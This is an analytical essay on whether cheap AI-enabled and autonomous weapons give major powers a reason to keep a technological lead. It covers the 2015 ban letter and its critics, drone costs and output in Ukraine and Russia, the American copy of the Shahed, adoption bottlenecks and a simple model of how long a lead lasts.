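# Why cheap AI weapons push major powers to keep a technological lead

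## The argument for staying ahead and where it was made

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have owned simple ones for decades. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both formerly of the Pentagon, cite the Patriot missile system and a shipborne gun called the Close-In Weapon System as examples in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, an October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The United States fielded both in the 1980s, and both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. These systems are expensive and belong to states. Much of the recent worry concerns cheaper weapons that a militia or criminal gang might assemble, such as small drones with commercial sensors and software.

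If AI weapons become cheap enough for almost anyone to own, a government might try to stop everyone, including itself, from developing them. Or it might conclude that its people are safe only while it stays ahead in the technology. The argument for staying ahead developed in 2015, in replies to a public letter that asked for a ban.

### The terms of the debate

"AI weapon" is a broader term than "autonomous weapon" and covers any weapon whose effect depends on AI. It includes a drone that a pilot flies until the last part of an attack, when the drone steers itself into the target the pilot has chosen. That drone is not autonomous, because a person picked the target. Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018) point out in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* that a machine can also have some autonomy without any AI, as an autopilot does.

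Proliferation is the spread of a weapon to more states and armed groups. Soviet engineers designed the Kalashnikov rifle for their own army in the 1940s, and militias across much of the world now carry it. A technological lead means having a working capability, or a counter to it, before others do. The United States had such a lead in nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

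A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. The French essay *Tuer sans décider* (La Grande Conversation, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a person must approve every shot, which is a handicap when speed decides the fight. If one state drops the rule to protect itself, its rival comes under pressure to drop it too, even if both have official doctrines that leave the decision to kill with humans.

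An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up its arms in response to the other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Two states that buy the same drones for unrelated reasons are therefore not in an arms race. Two states in a security dilemma may also avoid one if they can agree on limits.

Nobody has settled where autonomy begins. Horowitz and Kahn complain that people use the same terms for everything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides on its own whom to kill. They see autonomy as a spectrum, with a weapon's place on it depending on both the technology and how people choose to use it. They add that this year's rupture between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic arose partly from a disagreement over what "fully autonomous weapons" means.

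The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons covers systems that "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary (2026). The same summary notes that there is no agreed international definition. States discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Their expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026 (*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026), but the report contains only a "working characterization". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained that the test is what a system is capable of doing, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. A weapon built mainly for something else therefore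 still falls within the characterization if it has the capability.

The dispute matters here because some of these weapons are much more likely to be cheap than others. Ganascia and colleagues contrast two instructions that one might give a weapon. Attacking whatever is moving requires no AI at all, while attacking a person who resembles a sketch and is trying to hide is a hard problem in perception and judgement. Both weapons would count as autonomous, but we can infer little about the price of one from a forecast of the other's.

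### The open letter of 2015

On 28 July 2015, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires, researchers released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The copy that Stop Killer Robots (2015) distributed lists 20,171 signatories, including 2,981 AI and robotics researchers, and the institute has since counted 34,378 signatories in total on its own page. They joined a campaign by a coalition of 54 organisations from 25 countries, which had spent two years urging the UN to ban autonomous weapons, according to *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a Scientific American article by one of the coalition's members.

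The signatories meant weapons such as armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria, not cruise missiles or remotely piloted drones, for which humans make all the targeting decisions. They wrote that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". They predicted that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable" and would end with autonomous weapons becoming "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

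The comparison with the rifle rests on the claim that autonomous weapons need no costly or hard-to-obtain material, whereas nuclear weapons need fissile material. Every significant military power could therefore mass-produce autonomous weapons, and in time they would reach the black market. The signatories expected them to pass from there to terrorists, to dictators who want tighter control of their people and to warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. They concluded that states should ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

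In this account, the major powers fund the development of AI weapons as they race each other, and cheap versions then spread to others. Restraint by the major powers could therefore prevent the cheap weapons, or at least delay them. Fear of this spread still supports calls for a treaty. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warned that armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous weapons made to attack people, and that criminals and terrorists may use them.

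### The replies that turned cheapness around

Critics of the letter mostly accepted that the weapons would be cheap, but denied that restraint by the major powers would stop the weapons from appearing. If they are right, the low cost is a reason to prepare.

Tom Simpson, a philosopher at Oxford and a former Royal Marines commando, published the fullest version of this argument in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* on the day the letter was released. He granted that the world would be better if these weapons never existed. But he argued that the same is true of war, and no one thinks a country is wrong to prepare for war while others may start one. In his view, a country should accept a ban only if it will also "stick" with its rivals and enemies. He made an exception for weapons that are wrong in themselves, such as dum-dum bullets, but did not think autonomous weapons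 were among them.

Simpson then asked his readers to consider the signatories' comparison from the other side. If they had been responsible for arming the American infantry in the late 1940s, with simple and highly effective rifles on the way, should they not have developed the M16? He expected low-end autonomous weapons, the sort that small groups can assemble largely from commercial parts, to be in the wrong hands within twenty years, and he thought Western governments should prepare for that.

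The rifle example supports a weaker claim than Simpson needs. American engineers designed the M16 in the late 1950s, after the Kalashnikov was already in service, so the United States was following in this case. A rifle also does not shield anyone from other rifles. It lets soldiers fight on equal terms, which is a reason to have the weapon but not, by itself, a reason to have it first or to have a better one than everybody else. The example is also of little use to a government deciding how to protect civilians.

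Simpson's point about swarms goes further. Hundreds of small machines might make a coordinated attack, and he held that only a swarm can stop a swarm. If so, the defender needs the attacker's technology, and whether its software looks for machines or for people is "a matter of detail". He was addressing a gap in the letter. A critic had noted in The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* that the signatories, unlike the wider campaign, asked for a ban on offensive weapons only. In Simpson's view, the distinction between offensive and defensive weapons does not exist, and a government that builds the permitted defence has already built most of the offence. His argument depends heavily on the claim that guns, jamming or other means would fail against a swarm, but he offered no evidence for it.

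Simpson wanted regulation and serious work on arms control rather than simply a race. He argued that a ban might hold for high-end weapons, which need a state's industry, testing and networks, because few actors can make them and outsiders can see the test programmes. But it will not hold for technology "you can build in your basement". He also observed that the Kalashnikov spread largely because the Soviet Union armed the insurgents it favoured, and because its weapons turned up in failed states and dictatorships after it collapsed. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because if politics spread the rifle so widely, then how far a cheap weapon spreads depends partly on what the major powers do with it.

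Other replies relied more on the claim that autonomous weapons are inevitable. Evan Ackerman argued that nobody can prevent armed robots, and that the useful question is whether they could make fewer mistakes in combat than people do. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* set out to rebut Ackerman's article. Sam Wallace argued that people will turn civilian AI into weapons regardless of what governments agree to, so a government can choose between total surveillance and staying ahead.

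Wallace's starting point is hard to dismiss. Ganascia and colleagues, who do not want a race, also note that commercial information technology is now ahead of military technology, whereas military technology led until the late 1970s. But the choice Wallace offers is too narrow. Governments keep homemade bombs fairly rare without watching everyone, by controlling explosives and through ordinary police work, and a drone needs something to fire or detonate before it can do much harm. Such partial measures may prove too weak for AI weapons, but that would need to be shown. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Toby Walsh, who had all signed the letter, answered its critics in a rejoinder.

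Heather Roff, a military technology researcher at the think tank New America, helped draft the letter. The month after it came out, Roff described a race driven by both fear and low cost in Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots*. Roff wrote that a quadcopter with sensors, software and a gun was already possible in 2015, but would be crude and not very effective against larger weapons. Roff worried that such weapons would improve as states afraid of losing their technological edge kept advancing their technology, each trying to field weapons that could counter and survive the others'. Because the components cost very little (Roff's example was a $30 computer the size of a credit card), the older, cruder systems would pass to poorer states and armed groups while the leaders moved on to better ones.

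Roff argued against killer robots and wanted to prevent this race, but the article also answers an objection that Ganascia and colleagues raised three years later. They found the letter's two main claims plausible separately but implausible together. If only major powers can pay for the research, the weapons will not soon be cheap enough for everyone, and if the weapons are that cheap, major powers have no special part in bringing them about. They also pointed out that nuclear weapons started a race but stayed within a small group of countries. In Roff's account, both claims can be true because the leaders compete over high-end weapons while low-end ones spread more widely. The nuclear comparison is also weak, since the letter's signatories expected AI weapons to spread widely because they need no rare materials.

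Ganascia and colleagues also made the argument for staying ahead more plainly than anyone else had. If the technology were cheap enough to spread widely, they wrote, the major military powers would have a strong incentive to keep "a step ahead" to protect their populations. They meant this as another problem with the letter, but they gave it only one sentence and did not explain how being a step ahead would keep anyone safe.

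### The argument step by step

None of these writers set out the whole argument. Their parts of it combine into six steps, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. AI weapons will be cheap and widespread. Prices, parts lists and confirmed use by armed groups bear on this, as does the time between a state's first use of a capability and a non-state group's. The evidence has to keep low-end and high-end weapons apart, because a cheap homing drone does not show that a coordinated swarm will be cheap.

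2. Neither the threat of retaliation nor a treaty will restrain some of the holders. The test is how armed groups and hostile states have behaved with other weapons they could easily get, and whether a victim can tell who launched an anonymous drone. The lack of a treaty today proves little about whether one would work. The CCW's November 2026 conference produced no mandate to negotiate one because the United States and Russia opposed it, as JURIST reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), and neither of them is the basement builder whom Simpson thought no ban could reach.

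3. A government must therefore protect its people with counters, meaning ways to stop an attack that is already coming. Interception rates and costs from actual wars are the best evidence. They need to stand beside the record of measures that work earlier, such as policing and controls on explosives, since this step fails if those are enough.

4. Good counters require mastery of the weapon itself, and mastery must come before the threat does. This is a question for engineers. One would want to know whether the defences that work came from people who also build the attacking weapon, and how late a defender can start and still catch up. A state might learn what it needs from a few test models without ever fielding the weapon in numbers.

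5. Major powers therefore push ahead. Budgets and programmes can show that they do. Only official reasoning, in strategy papers and eventually in archives, can show that they do it for this reason. The official whom Roff quoted in 2015, Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work, had another one. Work feared that if American technical superiority eroded, deterrence would weaken and interventions overseas would cost more. Roff took China and Russia to be the adversaries in question, and nothing Work said concerned terrorists with cheap drones.

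6. Rivals see this and do the same. Here the evidence is timing and content: whether one state's programme changes after another's does, or whether both would have bought the same weapons anyway. If rivals do respond, Roff's mechanism feeds the result back into the first step, because each round of competition leaves more discarded technology for others to pick up.

The argument starts with the danger from small groups that hold low-end weapons and ends with major powers competing over high-end ones. A large state already has far more money and engineers than any militia, and it could stay ahead of militias without outpacing another large state. To show that it must stay ahead of everyone, the argument needs a further premise, either that what a rival power develops will soon reach those groups through leaks, copying or deliberate supply, or that the rival may attack the population itself.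 The Kalashnikov is a fairly good example of deliberate supply, since a major power handed it out. The premise about a rival's own attack would have little to do with cheapness, and would apply just as well to weapons that only a few states could ever afford.

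## How cheaply AI weapons spread and how long a lead in them lasts

The argument for staying ahead begins with the claim that AI weapons will be cheap and widespread. Armed drones already are, but most contain little or no AI and hardly any choose their own targets, so their price is only partial evidence for the claim.

### Prices and output

Most low-end drones today are one of two kinds. An FPV ("first-person-view") drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from its camera. A one-way attack drone is larger, looks more like a small aeroplane, and can fly hundreds of miles before exploding at its target.

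FPV drones cost hundreds of dollars each, and a $400 one destroyed a $19 million Russian helicopter (Chiu, 2026, *Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone*). Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now studies AI governance, writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that most of the expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000, while the Switchblade, an American weapon that also flies into its target, costs roughly $100,000. One-way attack drones cost more than FPV drones but far less than cruise missiles. The American model, LUCAS, costs $35,000, according to Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025).

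Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and wants to reach 20 million with foreign support, President Zelensky said in July, as Struck-Feshchenko reported in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Nearly all of these must be small, because a November estimate in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* put this year's output of FPV drones at 8 to 9 million. Ukraine makes an average of about 300 long-range drones a day, or some 110,000 a year, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026). By October the Ukrainian defence ministry's deliveries were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, as Powers reported in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026).

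The Russian figures are less certain because they come mostly from Ukrainian military intelligence. It told the outlet NV that Russia makes 10,000 drones a month (NV, *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*, 2026). This fits the order for more than 100,000 drones this year described in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (Katola, 2026). Leaked Russian documents suggest lower output. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that they describe a plant that could supply 28,000 more bodies a year for one-way attack drones and so raise output by 78%, which implies a starting output of about 36,000 a year. Either the documents use older output figures or the figure of 10,000 a month includes decoys and other types.

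Even on the lower figure, no militia could compete with this, since ten million drones at $400 each would cost $4 billion. A small group can kill people with the same weapon an army uses, but it can't fight the way an army does. The 2015 letter's description of weapons that everybody can afford fits a single drone, but a threat that depends on thousands of drones arriving together still requires a state or a state's help.

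### What AI guidance adds

Adding some AI to a small drone is cheap. Radio jamming is the main defence against FPV drones, and it often cuts the link to the pilot just before impact. Ukrainian start-ups therefore sell guidance that keeps the drone flying towards a target the pilot has already picked. Steckler reports that one of these firms, The Fourth Law, charges $300 per drone for its AI module. Steckler also cites a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%.

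If a $400 drone reaches its target 15% of the time, each arrival costs about $2,700. Adding a $300 module that raises the rate to 75% cuts that to about $930. This estimate is rough because the prices and success rates come from different products, and a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it. Steckler notes that precision remains low. Still, the difference is large enough that anyone who can get the module will probably prefer it to buying more drones.

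### How far autonomy has gone

A drone with this kind of guidance is not yet an autonomous weapon. Steckler found that every uncrewed system in the war still needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which suggests that its drones cannot yet operate without them.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that by 2025, Ukrainian units had software that let one operator mark a target and a group of drones then coordinate the strike. It also reports that nobody has yet observed a swarm in operational use that selects and attacks targets with no human input. In January 2026, the head of The Fourth Law, a company that sells drone autonomy, called the state of swarming "overstated". The remark carries some weight because the company has a commercial reason to say the opposite.

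Campaigners give a slightly different account, saying that armed drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few places but are not in widespread use, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The two accounts can both be true, since one concerns swarms and the other single drones, and both suggest that fully autonomous attack drones are rare. Outsiders have difficulty checking either account, because wreckage and video rarely show whether a person approved the last step of an attack.

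Steckler explains this mostly by physical limits. A small drone cannot carry the sensors, batteries and computers that reliable autonomy needs, and the best object-recognition models that fit on such devices perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. The drone has to tell a working tank from a burnt-out one, or a soldier from a civilian, through smoke and rain, while an enemy tries to fool it. Large aircraft have more room, and Steckler thinks the hardware for capable autonomy is close for machines like the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet built to fly beside fighters. Steckler expects many cheap drones with human operators and far fewer large autonomous ones.

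If that is right, high-end weapons will become fully autonomous before cheap ones like the 2015 letter's armed quadcopters, which hunt for people by themselves. For now, the cheapest weapons are not the most autonomous, but that may change. Onboard processors keep improving, and Steckler expects that sustained research could remove many of the technical limits.

### Who has the drones and how they got them

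There is no reliable count of the states and armed groups that use armed drones, because armed groups do not publish inventories and the total depends heavily on whether one includes a group that once dropped a grenade from a hobby drone. Known users include both states, such as Russia, Ukraine, Iran and the United States, and armed groups, such as the Houthis in Yemen, Hezbollah in Lebanon, the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) and Mexican drug cartels.

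The cartels are a useful case because no government armed them for a war. Kempkey and colleagues, citing another CSIS analysis, report 5 cartel drone attacks in Mexico in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Better reporting could explain some of the rise, but surely not most of it. The series ends in mid-2023. Because it counts attacks by drones of any kind, it shows how fast a criminal group can adopt a cheap flying weapon but not how fast one would adopt AI.

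Drones and the skills to use them have spread by several routes.

Kempkey and colleagues report that China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Investigators have found Nvidia processors made for small AI devices in drones on both sides of the war, and Steckler writes that Russia gets them through grey-market suppliers. Such parts are fairly easy to obtain, as the 2015 letter expected, but much of the trade in them depends on Chinese factories, because Chinese companies hold more than 80% of the world market for commercial drones.

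States can spread attack drones by selling them or giving them away. Iran developed the Shahed, the best-known one-way attack drone, and the Houthis were the first to use it, against Saudi Arabia in 2019, according to Bondar (2026), a CSIS brief on the weapon's history. An armed group thus had it in combat three years before Russia did. The Houthis got the drone from a state rather than through their own skill in electronics, much as other groups got Kalashnikovs from the Soviet Union. Russia received its first Iranian drones in August 2022 and agreed later that year to pay $1.75 billion for the right to make them at home.

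The other side can study and copy any drone that fails to explode. China showed its own version of the Shahed at an air show in 2024. The Shahed's Iranian engine was an unlicensed copy of a German one, and a second Russian factory later replaced it with Chinese copies of the same German design.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that trained people carry knowledge that can't be downloaded, such as how to work around jamming or fit a new weapon into existing tactics. Cartel operatives reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones, and Ukraine reportedly sent HTS about 150 drones and 20 experienced operators. Neither case explains much by itself because, as Kempkey and colleagues note, cartel attacks grew before the reports about the Legion, and HTS had been making drones since 2019.

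Published software should be the fastest route for AI capability to spread, because armed groups can download open models or pay for commercial services, and copying a file costs nothing. Yet Kempkey and colleagues conclude that only human skill, not AI capability, has moved out of conflict zones so far. They expect AI to follow the same paths, but say this is an inference.

Price matters for the first and last of these routes. Exports, gifts and, in part, the movement of trained people depend on government decisions.

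### How the United States came to copy Iran

The argument for staying ahead pictures a major power that invents weapons and lesser actors that copy them. The Shahed went the other way.

The American military obtained an Iranian Shahed drone and took it apart, an official said in TWZ's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*. SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, built an imitation, at first only as a target for American forces to test their defences against, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Uses Shahed-Class Strike Drone in First Combat Deployment*. Officials then noticed that the imitation would make a good cheap weapon. Turning it into one took roughly 12 months of development and testing, according to Sandboxx's *The LUCAS drone is a needed addition to America's arsenal*.

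SpektreWorks, which may have had as few as fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an American clone of Iran's Shahed drone. The first American squadron of one-way attack drones was in the Middle East by December. Defense One's *Shahed drone meets clone in US war on Iran* (2026) reported that the squadron used LUCAS in combat against Iran on 28 February 2026. EurAsian Times (2026) quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, on the origin of the design: "We captured it, pulled the guts out, sent it back to America."

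The imitation lag is the time between one side fielding a capability and others fielding an equivalent. For the Shahed, it was more than six years counting from the Houthi attacks of 2019, but about one year counting from the decision to build an equivalent. For most of the longer period, the United States did not want one. It had cruise missiles and bombers, and little interest in a slow propeller drone until the war in Ukraine showed what thousands of them could do.

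A long lag before rivals match a weapon can mean that it is hard to copy or only that they have not yet tried. A leading state that mistakes rivals' lack of effort for inability will overestimate its own safety. This mistake is especially easy to make with low-end weapons, which a capable state can reproduce within a year of deciding to.

The case is limited as evidence about AI. The first Shaheds used satellite navigation to fly to a location their operators had set before launch, which required no AI. The Americans mainly copied an idea and an airframe. Copying the software that lets a drone recognise a target might be easier than copying an airframe if the code is available, and harder if it is not.

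Iran also lost its lead to its own customer, Russia. Bondar argues that Russia has mastered the Shahed most thoroughly because it kept changing the drone. Two factories work in parallel, trying out improvised changes in combat, standardising those that succeed and dropping the rest, in a cycle that Bondar measures in weeks. The larger change to jet power took longer. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* estimates that Russia took about two and a half years to get from experimental jet versions to 3,000 a month, though another report from the same outlet puts output at 2,000. By August 2026 Russia was making more of the jets than of the older propeller model, according to UNN's *Производство реактивных «шахедов» в рф превысило выпуск обычных «Гераней-2»* (2026). The United States had first used its copy of the propeller model less than six months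 earlier.

### What spreads slowly

Political scientists have given two main explanations for why military leads can last even though cheap drones can spread this fast, one about using weapons and the other about making them.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, set out his adoption-capacity theory in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. The theory holds that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends on what each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. Organisational change means how far an armed force must alter its training, structure and idea of its own job. Young organisations that experiment a lot find such change easier than old ones with a fixed sense of their mission.

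Aircraft carriers require a great deal of money and organisational change, and few navies have ever run a serious carrier force. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but a group has to reorganise itself to use it. Horowitz used this to explain why older groups such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in Spain never adopted the tactic, even though they could easily have afforded it.

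The theory suggests that a new militia may adopt FPV drones faster than a rich army does, because the drones cost little and the militia has no helicopter pilots whose careers depend on the old way of fighting. The war in Ukraine partly supports this. Steckler quotes an analyst who recalls that senior Ukrainian leaders first resisted FPV drones, and later drones guided by fibre-optic cable, because they seemed low-tech. The leaders accepted them under pressure from the front, after Russia had gained an early advantage.

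Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued instead, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a 2019 article in the journal International Security, that advanced weapons became harder for latecomers to copy as they became more complex. This departs from an old view in economics that latecomers have it easy because they can copy the leader and avoid its mistakes. A modern fighter contains so many parts that affect one another that making them work together depends on know-how that experienced teams have built up through practice. A spy who steals the drawings does not get that know-how, and a country without a strong industrial and scientific base cannot do much with the drawings.

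Gilli and Gilli compared two attempts to catch up. Before the First World War, Germany matched Britain's new *Dreadnought* type of battleship within a few years. A century later, China had far more trouble matching the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite having much more stolen information to help it. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli doubted that the J-20 was truly the F-22's equal.

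LUCAS does not refute their argument, which concerns complex systems, because a Shahed is simple. A better objection is that AI is software, so unlike a jet engine, it can be copied perfectly by anyone who has the file. But a target-recognition model is only one part of a high-end weapon, and it depends on data from real battles, which nobody can buy on the open market. Britain, a wealthy country with a strong AI industry, evidently thought this data worth negotiating for. Powers mentions that it has signed an agreement with Ukraine for access to Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms.

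The two theories agree about the extremes. An FPV drone with a $300 guidance module is easy to make and fairly easy to use, so it should spread quickly. A fleet of uncrewed jets that work with crewed fighters, satellites and a command network is hard to make and to use. The cases in between are uncertain. A coordinated swarm of cheap drones might be a low-end weapon if its software leaks, or a high-end one if the difficulty lies in training, communications and resistance to jamming.

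### Eight bottlenecks in the richest military

Steckler's study of the United States shows that money does not remove these difficulties. The study draws on Steckler's service as an Army aviator and on interviews with American officials, Ukrainian soldiers and people in the defence industry. It sorts the obstacles to autonomous drones into eight groups.

| Bottleneck | One of Steckler's examples |
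|---|---|
| Technical problems | Researchers trained self-driving vehicles on crash data, and the vehicles then swerved so hard that they crashed more often. |
| Cultural inertia | The Army paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones for about a decade, though some units left the drones at home when they deployed. |
| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years and had delivered only hundreds by its deadline of August 2025. |
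| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk, a surveillance drone it had wanted to replace for over a decade. |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States, where weapons may not use Chinese components, is "literally 100 times more expensive". |
| Testing and evaluation | The Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flew a year after its 2012 contract, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. |
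| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. |
| Oversight | Pilots report waiting five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. |

The sixth row concerns a high-end machine and the third concerns mostly small ones, so the delays are not limited to complicated weapons. Replicator is the more worrying case for anyone who wants the United States to lead in cheap drones. Most of the systems it delivered were Switchblades, which cost $100,000 each and had performed poorly against the levels of jamming seen in Ukraine. Two officials who worked on the programme blamed the purchasing process. A committee of officers from the armed services chose the aircraft, and they may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well.

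Steckler does not discuss militias or cartels, but few of the eight obstacles would hinder them much. A cartel has no legislature to persuade, no testing office and no lawyers who must approve a strike. It does face the same technical limits as a state military, and it lacks the factories to produce drones in large numbers. It must also train its pilots, and Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective. Within those limits, a small group can start using a new low-end weapon as soon as it gets one.

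How much the bottlenecks matter also depends on whether a country is at war. Before 2022 Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it now takes as little as two weeks. When Steckler asked about the risk of new equipment failing at the front, one soldier replied that they did not care: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That attitude suits a $500 drone but would be reckless with a fighter jet that costs tens of millions, or with an autonomous weapon that might fire at the wrong people, so Steckler wants to modernise testing and oversight instead of abolishing them.

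Steckler doubts that the United States could wait and adapt once a major war began. Political will can shorten reviews overnight, but it cannot produce motors and batteries that only Chinese factories now make in quantity, or retrain an army in a few weeks. LUCAS is the encouraging exception, and it owed its speed partly to a small contract with a tiny specialised firm. CSET's *Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, a Georgetown University study of a single service, likewise concludes that integration, rather than invention, is the real test of innovation.

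### How long a lead lasts

A simple model shows how these delays affect a lead. Suppose that a leader fields an upgrade every *T* years, and that its rivals copy each upgrade after an imitation lag of *L* years. After each upgrade the leader is ahead for *L* years. The two sides are then level until the next upgrade arrives. So the share of the time that the leader is ahead is

share of time ahead = *L* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1.

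If rivals take six months to copy each upgrade, a leader that fields a new one every three years is ahead for six months out of every 36, or 17% of the time. A leader that fields one every six months is always ahead, because each upgrade arrives just as rivals finish copying the last.

| Imitation lag (*L*) | Time between upgrades (*T*) | Share of time ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 years | 17% |
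| 6 months | 1 year | 50% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 100% |
| 12 years | 10 years | 100% |

The last row roughly fits high-end aircraft, taking the twelve years between the F-22 and the J-20 as the lag. When copying takes that long, even a slow leader stays ahead. This may be why the American system of buying weapons, which Steckler describes as producing exquisite machines on twenty-year timelines, worked tolerably well for so long. It would do badly with low-end drones, because the lag is much shorter.

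A leader can lengthen its lead by slowing copying, through secrecy or export controls, or by fielding upgrades more often. Doubling *L* and halving *T* have the same effect in the formula. Copying is difficult to slow for low-end weapons, since the parts are on sale and every battle leaves wreckage for the other side to study, so the leader is left with fielding upgrades more often.

A single breakthrough, however clever, keeps the leader ahead for only *L* years. If rivals take six months to copy it, the lead lasts 5% of a decade, while twenty modest upgrades at six-month intervals would keep the leader ahead for the whole decade. If upgrades come faster than rivals can copy them, the gap grows to more than one generation. A force that improved its drones every six weeks, against rivals who needed six months to copy each change, would always be about four versions ahead. Bondar reaches a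 similar conclusion from the Russian factories, that advantage depends less on starting with the most advanced system than on being able to keep changing it once it is in combat.

The formula measures how long a lead lasts but not how large it is. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years but still mattered, and a sufficiently decisive AI weapon might likewise settle a war before anyone copied it. Nothing in the drone war has yet been that decisive. The formula also assumes that rivals only copy weapons, when they also invent them, as Iran did with the Shahed.

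Rivals can also cancel an upgrade's advantage without copying it. According to Bondar, a Ukrainian air force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming neutralises nearly half of Russia's one-way attack drones on some nights. Russia responded to the jamming with antennas that resist it better. A lead therefore lasts only until rivals copy the upgrade or find a counter, whichever happens first. For cheap drones, finding a counter may often be quicker, so the leader would have to upgrade even faster.

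Finally, the lag *L* differs from one rival to another. A cartel with no engineers may take years to copy what China could copy in months, unless somebody gives it the weapon, in which case the lag is just the delivery time. The United States could develop weapons more slowly than Russia and stay well ahead of every armed group that has to build its own drones. It needs to match the pace of Russia's factories only if it wants to lead Russia or China in low-end weapons, or if one of them is likely to pass its latest models on to such groups.

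## What a technological lead can do to protect a population

A lead in a weapon protects people only if the government uses it to stop attacks or make them less likely. It can do this in roughly five ways: build countermeasures early, learn what attacks to expect, deter attackers, stop others from acquiring the weapon, or bargain for limits. How well each one works depends mostly on who the attacker is.

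### Five uses of a lead

| Use of the lead | Rival state | Small state | Armed group | Lone attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building counters | Until the rival adapts | Often | Often, at guarded sites | Only where a defence already stands |
| Knowing what to expect | Partly, since rivals also invent | Mostly | Mostly | The weapon, but not the time or place |
| Deterring | Yes, but the lead adds little | Usually | Weakly, unless it holds territory | Hardly at all |
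| Stopping acquisition | Rarely for long | Sometimes, for high-end weapons | If the weapon needs something scarce | If the weapon needs something scarce |
| Bargaining for limits | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | No |

Defenses work best against opponents who have few weapons. According to Marginal Revolution's *Austin Vernon on drones (from my email)* (2024), the American military has expensive interceptors that can deal with small drone attacks in places like Syria, but it would need absurd numbers of them against a large opponent. How large an attack a defender can afford to stop depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of stopping one weapon divided by the cost of that weapon. Interceptors also protect only the places where they are deployed, so they will probably not stop someone who flies a drone into a crowd in an ordinary town.

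Knowing what to expect from a weapon is cheaper and depends less on being first. Iran developed the Shahed drone first, and the United States built a copy so that its forces could practise against it. A lead matters more when nobody else has built the weapon yet, because there is nothing to capture and study. But an attacker can still surprise a defender who knows the weapon well. Russia had faced small drones for three years when Ukraine smuggled some close to Russian air bases in 2025 and attacked the aircraft there. Schneier on Security's *The Ramifications of Ukraine’s Drone Attack* quotes a commentator who asked what would stop China from doing the same to American bases.

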